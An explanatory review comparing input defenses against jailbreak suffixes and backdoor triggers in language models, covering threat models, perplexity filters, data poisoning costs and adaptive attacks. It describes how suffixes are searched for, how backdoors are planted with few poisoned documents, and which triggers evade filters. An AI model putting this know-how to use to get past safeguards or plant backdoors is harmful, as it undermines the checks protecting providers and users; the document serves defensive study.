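# Input defenses shared between jailbreak suffixes and backdoor triggers

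## What are jailbreak suffixes and backdoor triggers, and why might one defense stop both?

An input defense inspects or rewrites the text going into a language model without changing the model. With a jailbreak suffix, the attacker searches for a string of text that makes an untampered model misbehave. With a backdoor trigger, the attacker tampers with the model beforehand so that a chosen word or phrase later sets off a hidden behavior. Researchers have proposed similar input defenses against both attacks, such as filters for improbable text, paraphrasing, and random edits to the prompt. There is reason to expect that a defense that works against one will also work against the other, but this has to be tested.

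### Refusal, and two ways around it

Developers train chat models such as ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tune the model on example answers and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to guide the training. When asked for a plan to break into a network, the trained model gives a short refusal, usually opening with an apology. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes such a model comply with a request it would normally refuse.

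People found the early jailbreaks largely by trial and error. What Zou, Wang and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, describe as the first automated method appeared in July 2023. Its product is an adversarial suffix, a string that a search algorithm finds and the attacker appends to the request. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, took this method as their test case. Their suffixes were 20 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a language model reads text), and the search ran for 500 steps on two small open chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco. The result usually reads as gibberish. A prompt carrying a suffix looks roughly like this, with an invented string that has no known effect on any model:

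> Tell me how to [something the model refuses]. lantern }] seven==verte Tuesday (of umbra

No one has modified the model that receives this prompt. The search found a weakness the model already had, and other models may well share it. *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) cites the finding that suffixes developed offline on Vicuna-7B also worked against ChatGPT and Claude.

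A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker puts into a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, by tampering with the training data or with the weights directly. The trigger is the word, phrase, style or condition in the input that activates the backdoor, and the payload is what the model then does. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) divides the attack into injection, when the attacker trains the model on poisoned data, and activation, when the trigger appears in an input. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a movie review, "I really love cf this 3D movie," in which "cf" is the trigger. A backdoored sentiment classifier handles the review normally without "cf", but when "cf" is present it outputs the label the attacker chose, regardless of the review's content.

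In a chat model the payload can be something looser than a fixed label. *Patcher* (2026) contrasts the standard backdoor, which forces one set response, with a jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model follow each harmful query that arrives with the trigger. Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probe before You Talk*, use the term backdoor unalignment for an attack of this sort. The trigger in one of their experiments was a phrase of mock Latin, so an attacked prompt had this form:

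> Tell me how to [something the model refuses]. Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra

The two prompts look similar, since each is a plain request followed by words unrelated to it. But the mock Latin works only because someone trained the model to respond to it. A clean copy of the same model should refuse the request with or without the extra words.

### One formula for both

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reformulation is All You Need*, put both attacks into a single optimization problem:

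$$\max_{A(x),\,\Delta\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(f(A(x);\,\theta+\Delta\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ is the output it should receive, $f$ is the model and $\theta$ is its weights. The loss $L$ grows as the model's output departs from $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the inputs in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker tries to make that average as large as possible by choosing $A(x)$, a change to the input, and $\Delta\theta$, a change to the weights.

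An adversarial input leaves the weights unchanged ($\Delta\theta=0$), so the attacker only has to find a good $A(x)$. A backdoor changes both the input and the weights. The input change is $A(x)=x\oplus t$, the text $x$ with a trigger $t$ added, and Jiang and colleagues also limit the size of $t$. The weight change must keep the model's average loss small on inputs without the trigger, or the owner would notice that something was wrong. For refusal, let $x$ be a harmful request and $y$ a refusal. The suffix attack then raises the loss through $A(x)$ alone, while backdoor unalignment raises it through $t$ and $\Delta\theta$ together.

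The condition $\Delta\theta=0$ carries over to jailbreak suffixes, but the requirement of subtlety does not. Jiang and colleagues had in mind older adversarial examples against language-processing models, so they constrain $A(x)$ to changes a reader would overlook, such as a typo or a rare word. A suffix of twenty gibberish tokens is easy to notice. Jain and colleagues argue that invisibility has little value to an attacker here, since no human checks what goes into a chat model, and they propose limiting the attacker's computing budget instead.

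Along with the formula, Jiang and colleagues claim that both attacks stem from how models encode text. The model gives a lot of weight to a feature that a human would treat as negligible, either because the model is fragile or because someone has tampered with it. If that is right, the defender may not need to know which attack is under way. A rewriting function $R$ would be enough if it made $f(R(A(x));\,\theta+\Delta\theta)$ equal $y$ again. Removing or breaking up the words that are irrelevant to the request leaves the bare request, which the model refuses. The backdoor would still be in the weights, but nothing would activate it. This idea has early support for backdoors, where Qi and colleagues found that the attack succeeded on every test sentence that kept its trigger word and on about 18% of those that had lost it.

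This reasoning assumes that the offending text can be separated from the meaning of the request. That holds well enough for gibberish suffixes and a stray trigger word such as "cf", but it is doubtful for other kinds of jailbreaks and triggers. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) traces triggers from inserted sentences (2019) and rare tokens (2020) to grammatical templates (2021), where the trigger is the structure of the sentence. Zhou and colleagues' catalog includes a quiz instruction rewritten in mock-Shakespearean English, with the archaic style as the trigger. Paraphrasing might still remove a template or style, but word deletion fails because there is no specific word to remove. Human-written jailbreaks pose a similar problem because they consist of ordinary, meaningful prose, and the perplexity-based classifier of Alon and Kamfonas missed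 all 23 such prompts in its test set.

A second assumption is that the model behaves well once the suffix or trigger is removed. In Jain and colleagues' 2023 tests, Vicuna-7B complied with only 5% of harmful requests when no suffix was present, so removing a suffix could return it to refusing most of them. Alpaca-7B complied with 95% of the requests even without a suffix, so a defense that only removes suffixes could not have made it safe.

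The formula describes both attacks in the same way, but it doesn't show that they work by the same mechanism. A suffix exploits a weakness that training failed to remove, while a trigger exploits an association that was deliberately trained into the model. An $R$ that works when $\Delta\theta=0$ may not work for a $\Delta\theta$ that the attacker was free to choose.

### Detecting an input and cleaning it

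An input defense is either a detector or a cleaner, though papers sometimes switch between the two without saying so. A detector scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. How to respond to a flagged input, such as with a refusal, a warning, or human review, is a separate decision. A cleaner alters every input, whether or not anything is wrong with it, and passes the altered text to the model. Jain and colleagues make the same division but call the two classes detection and preprocessing, with perplexity filtering in the first and paraphrasing in the second.

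The same perplexity test can be used to clean an input or to detect an attack. ONION, the defense of Qi and colleagues, cleans an input by deleting its words one at a time, measuring how far the perplexity falls each time, and removing the words whose deletion lowers it most. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022) turns this leave-one-out method into a detector by treating a large change in perplexity as an anomaly score for the whole input, and Yi and colleagues do much the same, keeping only the largest change. Results for ONION as a detector therefore don't show how well it cleans inputs, which is what it was designed to do. A detector can flag an input that the cleaner fails to clean fully, for instance when the trigger is several words long and the cleaner removes only some of them.

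Mistakes by detectors and cleaners also affect users differently. If a detector blocks every prompt it flags, a false alarm leaves an innocent user without an answer. A cleaner that alters a harmless prompt still lets the user get a reply, though the change may be enough to spoil it. Jain and colleagues suggest combining the two by paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector flags, so that a false alarm leads to a reworded prompt instead of a refusal.

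### How the measurements work

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under some language model. Alon and Kamfonas define it, for a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, as

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]$$

where $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. This is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If the model gives every token in a sentence a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity is 20; at one in a thousand, it is 1,000. The value depends on the model that does the scoring. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) objects to perplexity from large language models partly on this ground, that figures from different models are not comparable, and so a threshold tuned on one scorer is no guide to another.

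Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended behavior. If 79 of 100 prompts with a suffix draw compliance, the ASR is 79%. For a classifier with a fixed target label, *Plato's Form* (2026) writes it as

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t}\mathbb{I}\big(f(x_i^{\mathrm{trigger}})=y_t\big)$$

which counts the triggered inputs that receive the attacker's label $y_t$ and divides by their number $N_t$. A cleaner should bring this figure down without hurting accuracy on inputs that carry no trigger, and papers on classifiers normally report both.

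A refusal has no single label to check, so Jain and colleagues, following Zou and colleagues, counted an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot", "I apologize", "illegal" and "Hello!". A reply that complied in full but mentioned that the act was illegal would therefore count as a failed attack, and incoherent babble would count as a success if it avoided the listed phrases. An ASR of 30% on a sentiment classifier and 30% on a chat model thus measure different things, and a fall in one is not directly comparable with a fall in the other.

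Detectors are evaluated with other measures, such as AUROC and TPR at 5% FPR. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a random attacked input above a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. TPR at 5% FPR (the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 5%) is the share of attacked inputs the detector catches when its threshold is set to flag 5% of clean inputs. A value of 40% means it catches 40 of every 100 attacked inputs and wrongly flags 5 of every 100 clean ones.

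A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most attacks at a low false positive rate. Yi and colleagues tested a detector that deletes words one by one and measures how much the model's output changes. Against one backdoored model, its AUROC was 89.1%, but its TPR was only 4% at 5% FPR. This can happen when a small group of clean inputs scores higher than nearly all the attacked ones. The group barely lowers the AUROC, which averages over all pairs of clean and attacked inputs, but it pushes the threshold needed for 5% FPR above most of the attacks' scores. For a detector that has to run on real traffic, TPR at a low FPR is the first number to check.

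The studies also differ in what they count as a clean input. In Yi and colleagues' tests, it is any input without the trigger, including harmful requests as well as innocent ones. Alon and Kamfonas compared their suffix prompts with ordinary instructions, questions, passages and code requests. A detector that reacts to harmful content would therefore do well in Alon and Kamfonas's comparison but poorly in Yi and colleagues' tests.

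### Two lines of descent

The backdoor defenses came first. Jiang and colleagues list STRIP (2019) among the input defenses. It mixes an input with random noise and checks whether the predictions stay consistent. ONION followed in 2020, and *RAP* (2021) uses a specially built word perturbation to separate triggered inputs from clean ones. Paraphrasing has also been used against backdoors. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) credits Qi and colleagues with using back-translation, which translates text into another language and back, against syntactic triggers. The jailbreak defenses followed the suffix attack of July 2023. Within months, Alon and Kamfonas proposed perplexity as a detector, Jain and colleagues tested perplexity filters and paraphrasing, and Robey, Wong and colleagues proposed *SmoothLLM* (2023), which runs the model on several randomly altered copies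 of a prompt and aggregates the results.

The two perplexity papers, by Alon and Kamfonas and by Jain and colleagues, do not cite ONION, STRIP, RAP or any other backdoor defense, so their citations give no evidence of borrowing. The earlier perplexity work that Alon and Kamfonas cite is about fluent adversarial examples for grammatical parsing, and Jain and colleagues took their categories from computer vision. Alon and Kamfonas used the same scoring model as Qi and colleagues, GPT-2, but apparently chose it independently. In 2025, Yi and colleagues cited both literatures and described a suffix that works on many different requests as a kind of "natural trigger", which exists in the model although nobody planted it.

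## What does each threat assume about the attacker and the defender?

A suffix that works on many requests may behave like a trigger that nobody planted, but its user has much less control over the model than someone who planted a trigger. Security researchers describe such differences in a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, what each side can do, and in what order they act. The table compares the usual forms of the two threats, a suffix found by a search algorithm and a trigger deliberately trained into the model.

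| | Jailbreak suffix | Backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker can change | The prompt | The training data or the weights, and often the prompt too |
| When the attacker settles on the string | Any time before sending the prompt | Before the poisoned training or the weight edit |
| What limits the string's form | It has to work on weights the attacker cannot change | The model has to be able to learn it, and a secret trigger should be rare in ordinary use |
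| What the search costs | About 513,000 model evaluations in the standard test case | Nothing; the cost lies in reaching the data or the weights |
| Who types it | The attacker | The attacker, or a user who doesn't know it is a trigger |
| What the defender can inspect | The prompt, the reply and, for the defender's own model, untampered weights | The prompt and the reply; sometimes also the training data and weights, after the tampering |

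*BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses, covers four ways to plant a backdoor, including poisoning the training data and changing the weights directly. As Zhou and colleagues point out, practitioners commonly download public datasets and pretrained models to fine-tune for their own purposes, so an attacker can upload a poisoned version of either without having to break into a developer's computers.

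Jain and colleagues observe that an attacker with a model's weights could fine-tune the refusals away and would then have no use for a suffix. Such an attacker still has a reason to plant a backdoor when somebody else is going to run the model. Yi and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads a model to a platform such as Hugging Face and lets application developers use it only through an API that takes in text and returns text. A model that never refused would fail the developers' safety audit, but the backdoored model passes because the auditors' harmful prompts don't contain the trigger.

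### Finding a string and choosing one

On the page the attacks look alike. *UniGuardian* (2025) groups backdoors with adversarial attacks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider slips into the model's input) under the name "prompt trigger attacks", since in each of them the attacker adds some pattern $t$ to a prompt $x$. The difference lies in what the attacker has to solve for. With a suffix, $\Delta\theta=0$ in the formula of Jiang and colleagues, and only the string can vary. *BackdoorLLM* has this objective for planting a backdoor through fine-tuning:

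$$\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(f_\theta(x_c),y_c)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}(f_\theta(x_b),y_b)\big]$$

Here $x_c$ and $y_c$ are an ordinary instruction and its proper response, $x_b$ is an instruction containing the trigger, $y_b$ is the response the attacker wants to it, and $\lambda$ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behavior. The backdoor attacker picks a trigger, keeps it fixed, and adjusts the model's weights to respond to it, whereas a jailbreaker has to find a string that works on the model as it is.

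Suffixes tend to be gibberish because the search algorithm keeps whatever token changes make compliance more likely, and its plain version doesn't reward readable text. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* found that effective attacks rely on pairs of adjacent tokens that are rare in real text or never occur there. Jailbreaks produced in other ways need not be gibberish. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) report in *The Attacker Moves Second* that expert humans, who write their jailbreaks by creative trial and error, routinely do better than the automated searches.

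The attacker is largely free to choose the trigger's form. It can be a nonsense word, but *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) uses a topic. The attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the model answers questions on that topic as if they came with a hidden instruction. Neither the hidden instruction nor a description of the topic appears in the poisoned data, and the prompts that later activate the backdoor contain no inserted string. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a composite backdoor, which has several keys scattered over different parts of the prompt. The payload appears only when all the keys are present.

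The attacker's choice of trigger has limits. A trigger that turned up often in ordinary prompts would set off the payload by accident and give the backdoor away. The model must also learn to respond to the trigger without responding to everything that resembles it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured this with near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but different trigger on which the model still behaves normally, and found that it stayed high in the paper's experiments. Neither limit requires the trigger to be improbable text, however. A filter for improbable text can catch suffixes because the attacker's search produces such text as a side effect, but it can catch a backdoor trigger only if the attacker happened to choose an odd one.

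### Who gets to respond to whom

A jailbreaker whose prompt is blocked by a filter can try a different one. In "The Attacker Moves Second", Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The attacker needs more attempts but no new access. A blocked prompt might even help by showing the attacker that this version didn't work.

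With backdoors, the order is reversed. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can inspect the dataset and the trained model afterwards. Once training is over, the attacker can't change the trigger the model learned. If a filter catches that trigger and near-trigger accuracy is high, a similar phrase probably won't work in its place. The attacker can still reword the rest of the prompt, but the trigger has to reach the model more or less intact.

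However, the attacker may have prepared for the filter. The word-deleting filter ONION has been public since 2020, so anyone planning a backdoor today can test candidate triggers against it before poisoning anything and keep one that survives. The defender therefore benefits from moving second only if the defense is new or the attacker didn't know which one to expect. A jailbreaker can guess wrong about the filter many times, while a backdoor attacker gets one guess per training run, but a trigger that evades the filter keeps working for as long as people use the model.

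An attacker who hosts the model can adapt to a defense more easily. In Yi and colleagues' scenario, the attacker controls the API, so if a filter caught one trigger, nothing obvious would prevent the attacker from switching to a model retrained with a new one. The timing asymmetry is strongest when the attacker has poisoned a public dataset or released weights and has no control over the copies that others run.

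### Triggers that users type without knowing it

In both jailbreaks and backdoor unalignment, the person typing the prompt is the attacker. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such backdoors "triggered by attacker" and distinguishes them from backdoors "triggered by user", in which the trigger is a common word that the user types without knowing its effect. In the paper's example, a user asks about President Trump and the backdoored model answers with a slant that the attacker chose. The paper counts the user as the victim when an unwitting user types the trigger, but counts the model's provider as the victim when the attacker types it, because the attack damages the provider's reputation or makes an AI agent do something harmful.

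Who is affected by blocking the input therefore depends on the attack. If a filter blocks a harmful request with a secret phrase attached, only the attacker loses anything. If it blocks a question because the word "Trump" is a trigger, it protects the user from a manipulated answer but leaves a legitimate question unanswered, as it would for everyone else who asked about him. *BadLingual* (2025) uses the language of the query as the trigger. The attacker picks a group of speakers, and the model misbehaves when anyone writes to it in their language, so a provider who blocked this trigger would refuse service to the whole group.

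Cleaning the input isn't much better. Deleting "Trump" from a question about Trump removes its subject, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the name. Translating the prompt should avoid a language trigger, since the model is supposed to behave normally in other languages, but the user would then need the answer translated back. Measuring perplexity helps little with either trigger, because the prompts are ordinary text written by ordinary users.

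Wang and colleagues avoid the problem with their own detector, which checks the model's output. It tracks the probability the model assigns to each token of its reply and flags long runs in which every token has a probability near 1, a pattern they found typical of a memorized payload. A user can run such a check without the provider's help, which matters if the provider planted the backdoor. Triggers typed by the attacker are the fairer match for jailbreaks in the rest of the comparison, since in both cases a hostile person sends the prompt and the defender loses nothing by refusing it.

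### What the defender can inspect

The terms for access are often confusing because the two literatures apply them to different people. Jain and colleagues call a test white-box when the attacker knows every part of the defense. In their gray-box setting, key parts such as the filter's model and the chatbot's weights are secret, and they consider this more realistic for a service like ChatGPT. Yi and colleagues use the same words for the defender's access to the suspect model. A white-box defender can read the weights, a gray-box defender can read the output probabilities, and a black-box defender can only send text and read the reply. In a backdoor paper, "black-box defense" therefore refers to the limited access the defender needs, not to what the attacker knows.

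Input defenses suit the black-box defender, who cannot repair a model that somebody else hosts. A defender with the weights can also change the model itself. *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (2026) tests its backdoor against seven defenses, several of which alter the model, for instance by retraining it for safety or storing its weights at lower precision. A suffix attack leaves the model unchanged, so the defender has no tampering to undo and can only make the model more robust than it was.

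Inspecting the model and inspecting its inputs can also catch different things. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) edits a model's weights while barely changing some of its normal behavior, but warns that this doesn't hide the attack from input defenses, because the trigger still has to appear in the prompt. The backdoor in *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (2026) needs both a trigger token in the prompt and a particular optimization in the software that runs the model. An input filter could still stop this attack by removing the token, but it can't inspect the optimization. An audit of the same weights on software without that optimization would find nothing wrong, even if the auditors happened to type the token.

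### Does a computing budget limit the attacker?

Research on attacks against image classifiers usually limits how much the attacker may change the picture, because those attacks were surprising for using images that looked normal to a person but still fooled the classifier. Jain and colleagues argue that this limit makes little sense for prompts that no human checks. Limiting length would hardly help either, they argue, because a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) is far longer than any suffix needs to be. They propose limiting the attacker's computation instead, measured by the number of model evaluations.

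Their main reason is the amount of computation an attack requires. One gradient computation can be enough to attack an image classifier, whereas the suffix search of Zou and colleagues takes thousands of model evaluations. Jain and colleagues put the difference at five to six orders of magnitude, and allowed their own attacker the same 513,000 evaluations, spread over two models, that Zou and colleagues had used. They add that limiting evaluations also indirectly limits suffix length. Each extra token enlarges the space of possible strings, and a search that can test only a limited number of them may do no better with a longer suffix. If computation is the attacker's main constraint, a defense that greatly increases the computation needed for each attack is useful, even if someone could eventually break it.

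Later work accepts the computational budget as a way to compare attacks but doubts that it provides security. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* also counts the attacker's computation, but it favors a filter that attackers can test against with little computation. A filter that uses the chat model's own perplexity would make each attempt take more computation, and its apparent strength might reflect that more than any real robustness. The paper also says that the low success rates Jain and colleagues reported for attacks adapted to their perplexity filter gave "a false sense of security", since stronger adapted attacks succeeded even on safety-tuned models. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. They accept that some real security rests on computational difficulty, as in cryptography, but say that a defense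 falls far short of that standard if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Jain and colleagues had left open whether text search would soon improve, so the disagreement is partly about how long attacks can be expected to require so much computation.

Half of Jain and colleagues' argument applies to backdoors. Nobody reads the prompts here either, so limiting the trigger's size makes little sense, and a trigger that consists of a topic or a language has no obvious size to limit. The proposal to count model evaluations does not apply, because choosing a trigger requires none. In a data-poisoning attack, the victim even supplies the computation, since the developer trains the model on the poisoned data. An attacker who holds the weights must do some work, but *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes* (2025) reports an attack that takes only minutes.

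According to *Patcher*, suffix attacks typically need heavy computation for each query or depend on a string found on one model also working on another, while a backdoor persists in the weights and can be used repeatedly. This somewhat overstates the difference, because a universal suffix can also be reused on every request it works for, without repeating the search that found it. When the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, the suffix stops being reusable and the attacker has to search again.

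### What it costs to plant a trigger

A backdoor attacker is limited by access, and Souly and colleagues measured how much access data poisoning requires. They began with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text gathered largely from the public web. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of this text, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so poisoning them would then take an unrealistic number of documents.

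Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They measured success by the rise in the output's perplexity when the trigger was present, and treated a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200. This held even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data.

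An attacker might be able to reach far more than that. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be roughly 0.27% of Dolma, a typical open pretraining dataset. This is over a thousand times the share that was enough for the 13-billion-parameter model.

In a second set of experiments, closer to a jailbreak than the gibberish ones, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same with GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. They consider poisoning at the fine-tuning stage less well understood in practice, because an attacker would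 have to gain access to the fine-tuning data, for example by infiltrating the contractors who write it.

These figures are for planting a backdoor, and keeping it there may take more. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text, a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German slowly weakened. They did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the safety training that chat models get before release, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites work in which such backdoors survived with between 0.01% and 0.1% of the data poisoned, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues needed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attack success rate rose steadily as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its authors expect frontier models, which are orders of magnitude larger, to be at least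 as vulnerable, but they could not afford to test this.

Souly and colleagues did not test their triggers against input filters, so it is also unknown whether a trigger that gets past a filter takes more poisoned documents to plant than one that doesn't. If it does, filters would make backdoors harder to plant, much as Jain and colleagues hoped they would make suffixes harder to find, though the attacker would need more documents instead of more model evaluations.

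## Do perplexity filters catch both?

Perplexity filters caught nearly every jailbreak suffix in 2023 tests, but how well they catch backdoor triggers depends on the trigger. In one 2025 test, a filter that works by deleting words flagged 87% of prompts with a three-word mock-Latin trigger and none of those with a one-word trigger. Part of the difference comes from how a filter combines the probabilities of individual tokens into a score for the prompt. The rest arises because attackers have to search for a suffix that works but can choose almost any text as a trigger.

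### Three ways to score a prompt

Every perplexity filter starts from the same numbers, the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The simplest filter that Jain and colleagues tested averages them over the whole prompt $X$ and lets the prompt through if the average stays below a threshold $T$:

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})<T$$

The left side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

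A long ordinary prompt can dilute a short run of nonsense until the average looks normal. Jain and colleagues therefore also tested a windowed filter, which averages over short stretches of $w$ tokens and judges the prompt by its worst stretch:

$$\max_j\left[-\frac{1}{w}\sum_{i=j}^{j+w-1}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i})\right]<T_w$$

They set $w$ to 10 in their main tests.

Leave-one-out filtering works on single words. In ONION, Qi and colleagues use GPT-2 to compute the perplexity $p_0$ of a sentence, and then the perplexity $p_i$ of the same sentence without its $i$-th word. The word's suspicion score is the difference:

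$$f_i=p_0-p_i$$

A word that fits its sentence has a score near or below zero, while a stray word such as "cf" has a large positive score. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold $t_s$. Qi and colleagues used clean sentences to set this threshold as low as they could without hurting the classifier's accuracy. They also tried two slower, more elaborate procedures for choosing which words to delete together, but these did no better.

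The scores also depend on which model supplies the probabilities. *LatentBreak* (2025), which presents a new jailbreak, implements detectors that use the perplexity of the chat model under attack and one that uses a separate model. It warns that some models are worse than others at registering a local rise in perplexity over an adversarial passage. Backdoors may be a further reason to use a separate model, because a model trained on poisoned text that repeats its trigger many times could assign the trigger a lower perplexity than an untampered model does.

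### A worked example

Suppose a request of 30 tokens has an average negative log-probability of 3 per token, which gives a perplexity of $e^3\approx 20$. An attacker adds either a suffix of 20 tokens at 8 each or a trigger of 2 tokens at 9 each. All these numbers are invented. The whole-prompt perplexities become

$$\exp\left(\frac{30\cdot 3+20\cdot 8}{50}\right)\approx 148\qquad\text{and}\qquad\exp\left(\frac{30\cdot 3+2\cdot 9}{32}\right)\approx 29$$

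The trigger's tokens are each less probable than the suffix's, but there are too few of them to change the average much. The table also includes the other two scores. The window is the last ten tokens of the prompt, and the last column is calculated assuming that deleting a token doesn't change the others' probabilities.

| Invented prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Perplexity of the last ten tokens | Fall in perplexity when one added token goes |
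|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 20 | 20 | (nothing added) |
| Request with suffix | 148 | 2,981 | 8.8, or 6% |
| Request with trigger | 29 | 67 | 4.8, or 17% |

A perplexity threshold of 100 for the whole prompt would catch the suffix but miss the trigger. A threshold of 25 would catch the trigger but also flag a great many ordinary prompts. Deleting one word at a time works better for the trigger, because removing either trigger token eliminates more than half of the rise in perplexity from 20 to 29. Removing one suffix token eliminates only about 7% of the rise the suffix causes, because the other nineteen tokens remain.

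ONION, however, scores a token by the absolute fall in perplexity when that token is removed. By this measure, a suffix token (8.8) looks more suspicious than a trigger token (4.8), but only because its fall starts from a higher perplexity. A filter that used the percentage fall would rank the trigger token higher. So a threshold tuned on one threat may not suit the other, even with the same formula.

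Rare but legitimate words can also look more suspicious than a trigger. Suppose one of the 30 request tokens is a rare name with a negative log-probability of 8, and the request's average is still 3. Deleting the name lowers the perplexity by 3.2. Deleting a one-token trigger at 6, an unusual word but not gibberish, would lower it by only 2.0, so the clean prompt would look more suspicious than the attacked one.

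Longer requests make both the suffix and the trigger harder to detect from whole-prompt perplexity. With a request of 300 tokens instead of 30, the suffix raises whole-prompt perplexity only to about 27, and deleting one of the two trigger tokens lowers whole-prompt perplexity by only 0.4. The ten-token window over the suffix still has a perplexity of 2,981, so windows work better against a long block of nonsense.

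### Suffixes against the filters of 2023

Jain and colleagues set each filter's threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, so that the filter would react only to what the attacker had added. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1% of the suffix prompts on each of five chat models, and the windowed filter let through none. Without a filter, the same suffixes had succeeded 79% of the time on Vicuna-7B and 96% on Guanaco-7B.

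The filters also flagged harmless prompts. Of the ordinary instructions in the AlpacaEval benchmark, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The windowed figure ranged from 2.5% with ChatGLM as the scoring model to 16% with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues thought that turning away about one user in ten would be untenable. Some of these false alarms probably occurred because they set the threshold using a collection of similar short requests, which vary less than what people ask a chatbot for.

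They went on to test an attacker who knows about the filter. The suffix search normally minimizes a loss $C$, which is low when the model is likely to comply. The adaptive version adds a penalty $P$ for perplexity, with a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and minimizes the sum:

$$\alpha P+(1-\alpha)\,C$$

At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. At higher weights, the search produced more fluent prompts that got less compliance, and the success rate soon fell below that of the plain requests without a suffix. In computer vision, an optimizer would normally satisfy both terms easily, and Jain and colleagues took its failure here as a sign that filtering might be stronger for text.

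The test of shorter suffixes is less reassuring. With the weight still at 0.1, ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time, against 32% for twenty-token ones, and 32% of them passed the ten-token window filter, against 17%. If success and passing the filter were independent, about 17% of the ten-token suffixes would have done both, compared with 5% of the twenty-token ones. Shortening the suffix would therefore have roughly tripled the attacker's yield with the same search algorithm.

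Alon and Kamfonas focused on false alarms. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 suffix prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones, from conversations with GPT-4 to requests for code. Nearly 90% of the suffix prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200 except those that still contained the row of twenty exclamation marks from which the suffix search starts, which Alon and Kamfonas did not count as real attacks. Although such a row looks strange to a person, these prompts had a perplexity below 18, presumably because GPT-2 assigns a high probability to another exclamation mark after several in a row.

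Some ordinary prompts, however, had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many were single words or short phrases, and perplexity rose especially when they included foreign words, mathematics, code or spelling mistakes. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that doubling the final "d" in "This film is good" raises its perplexity under GPT-2 from 137 to 1,045. The best single threshold in Alon and Kamfonas's data was about 1,000, so a filter set there would have flagged the sentence for that one typo.

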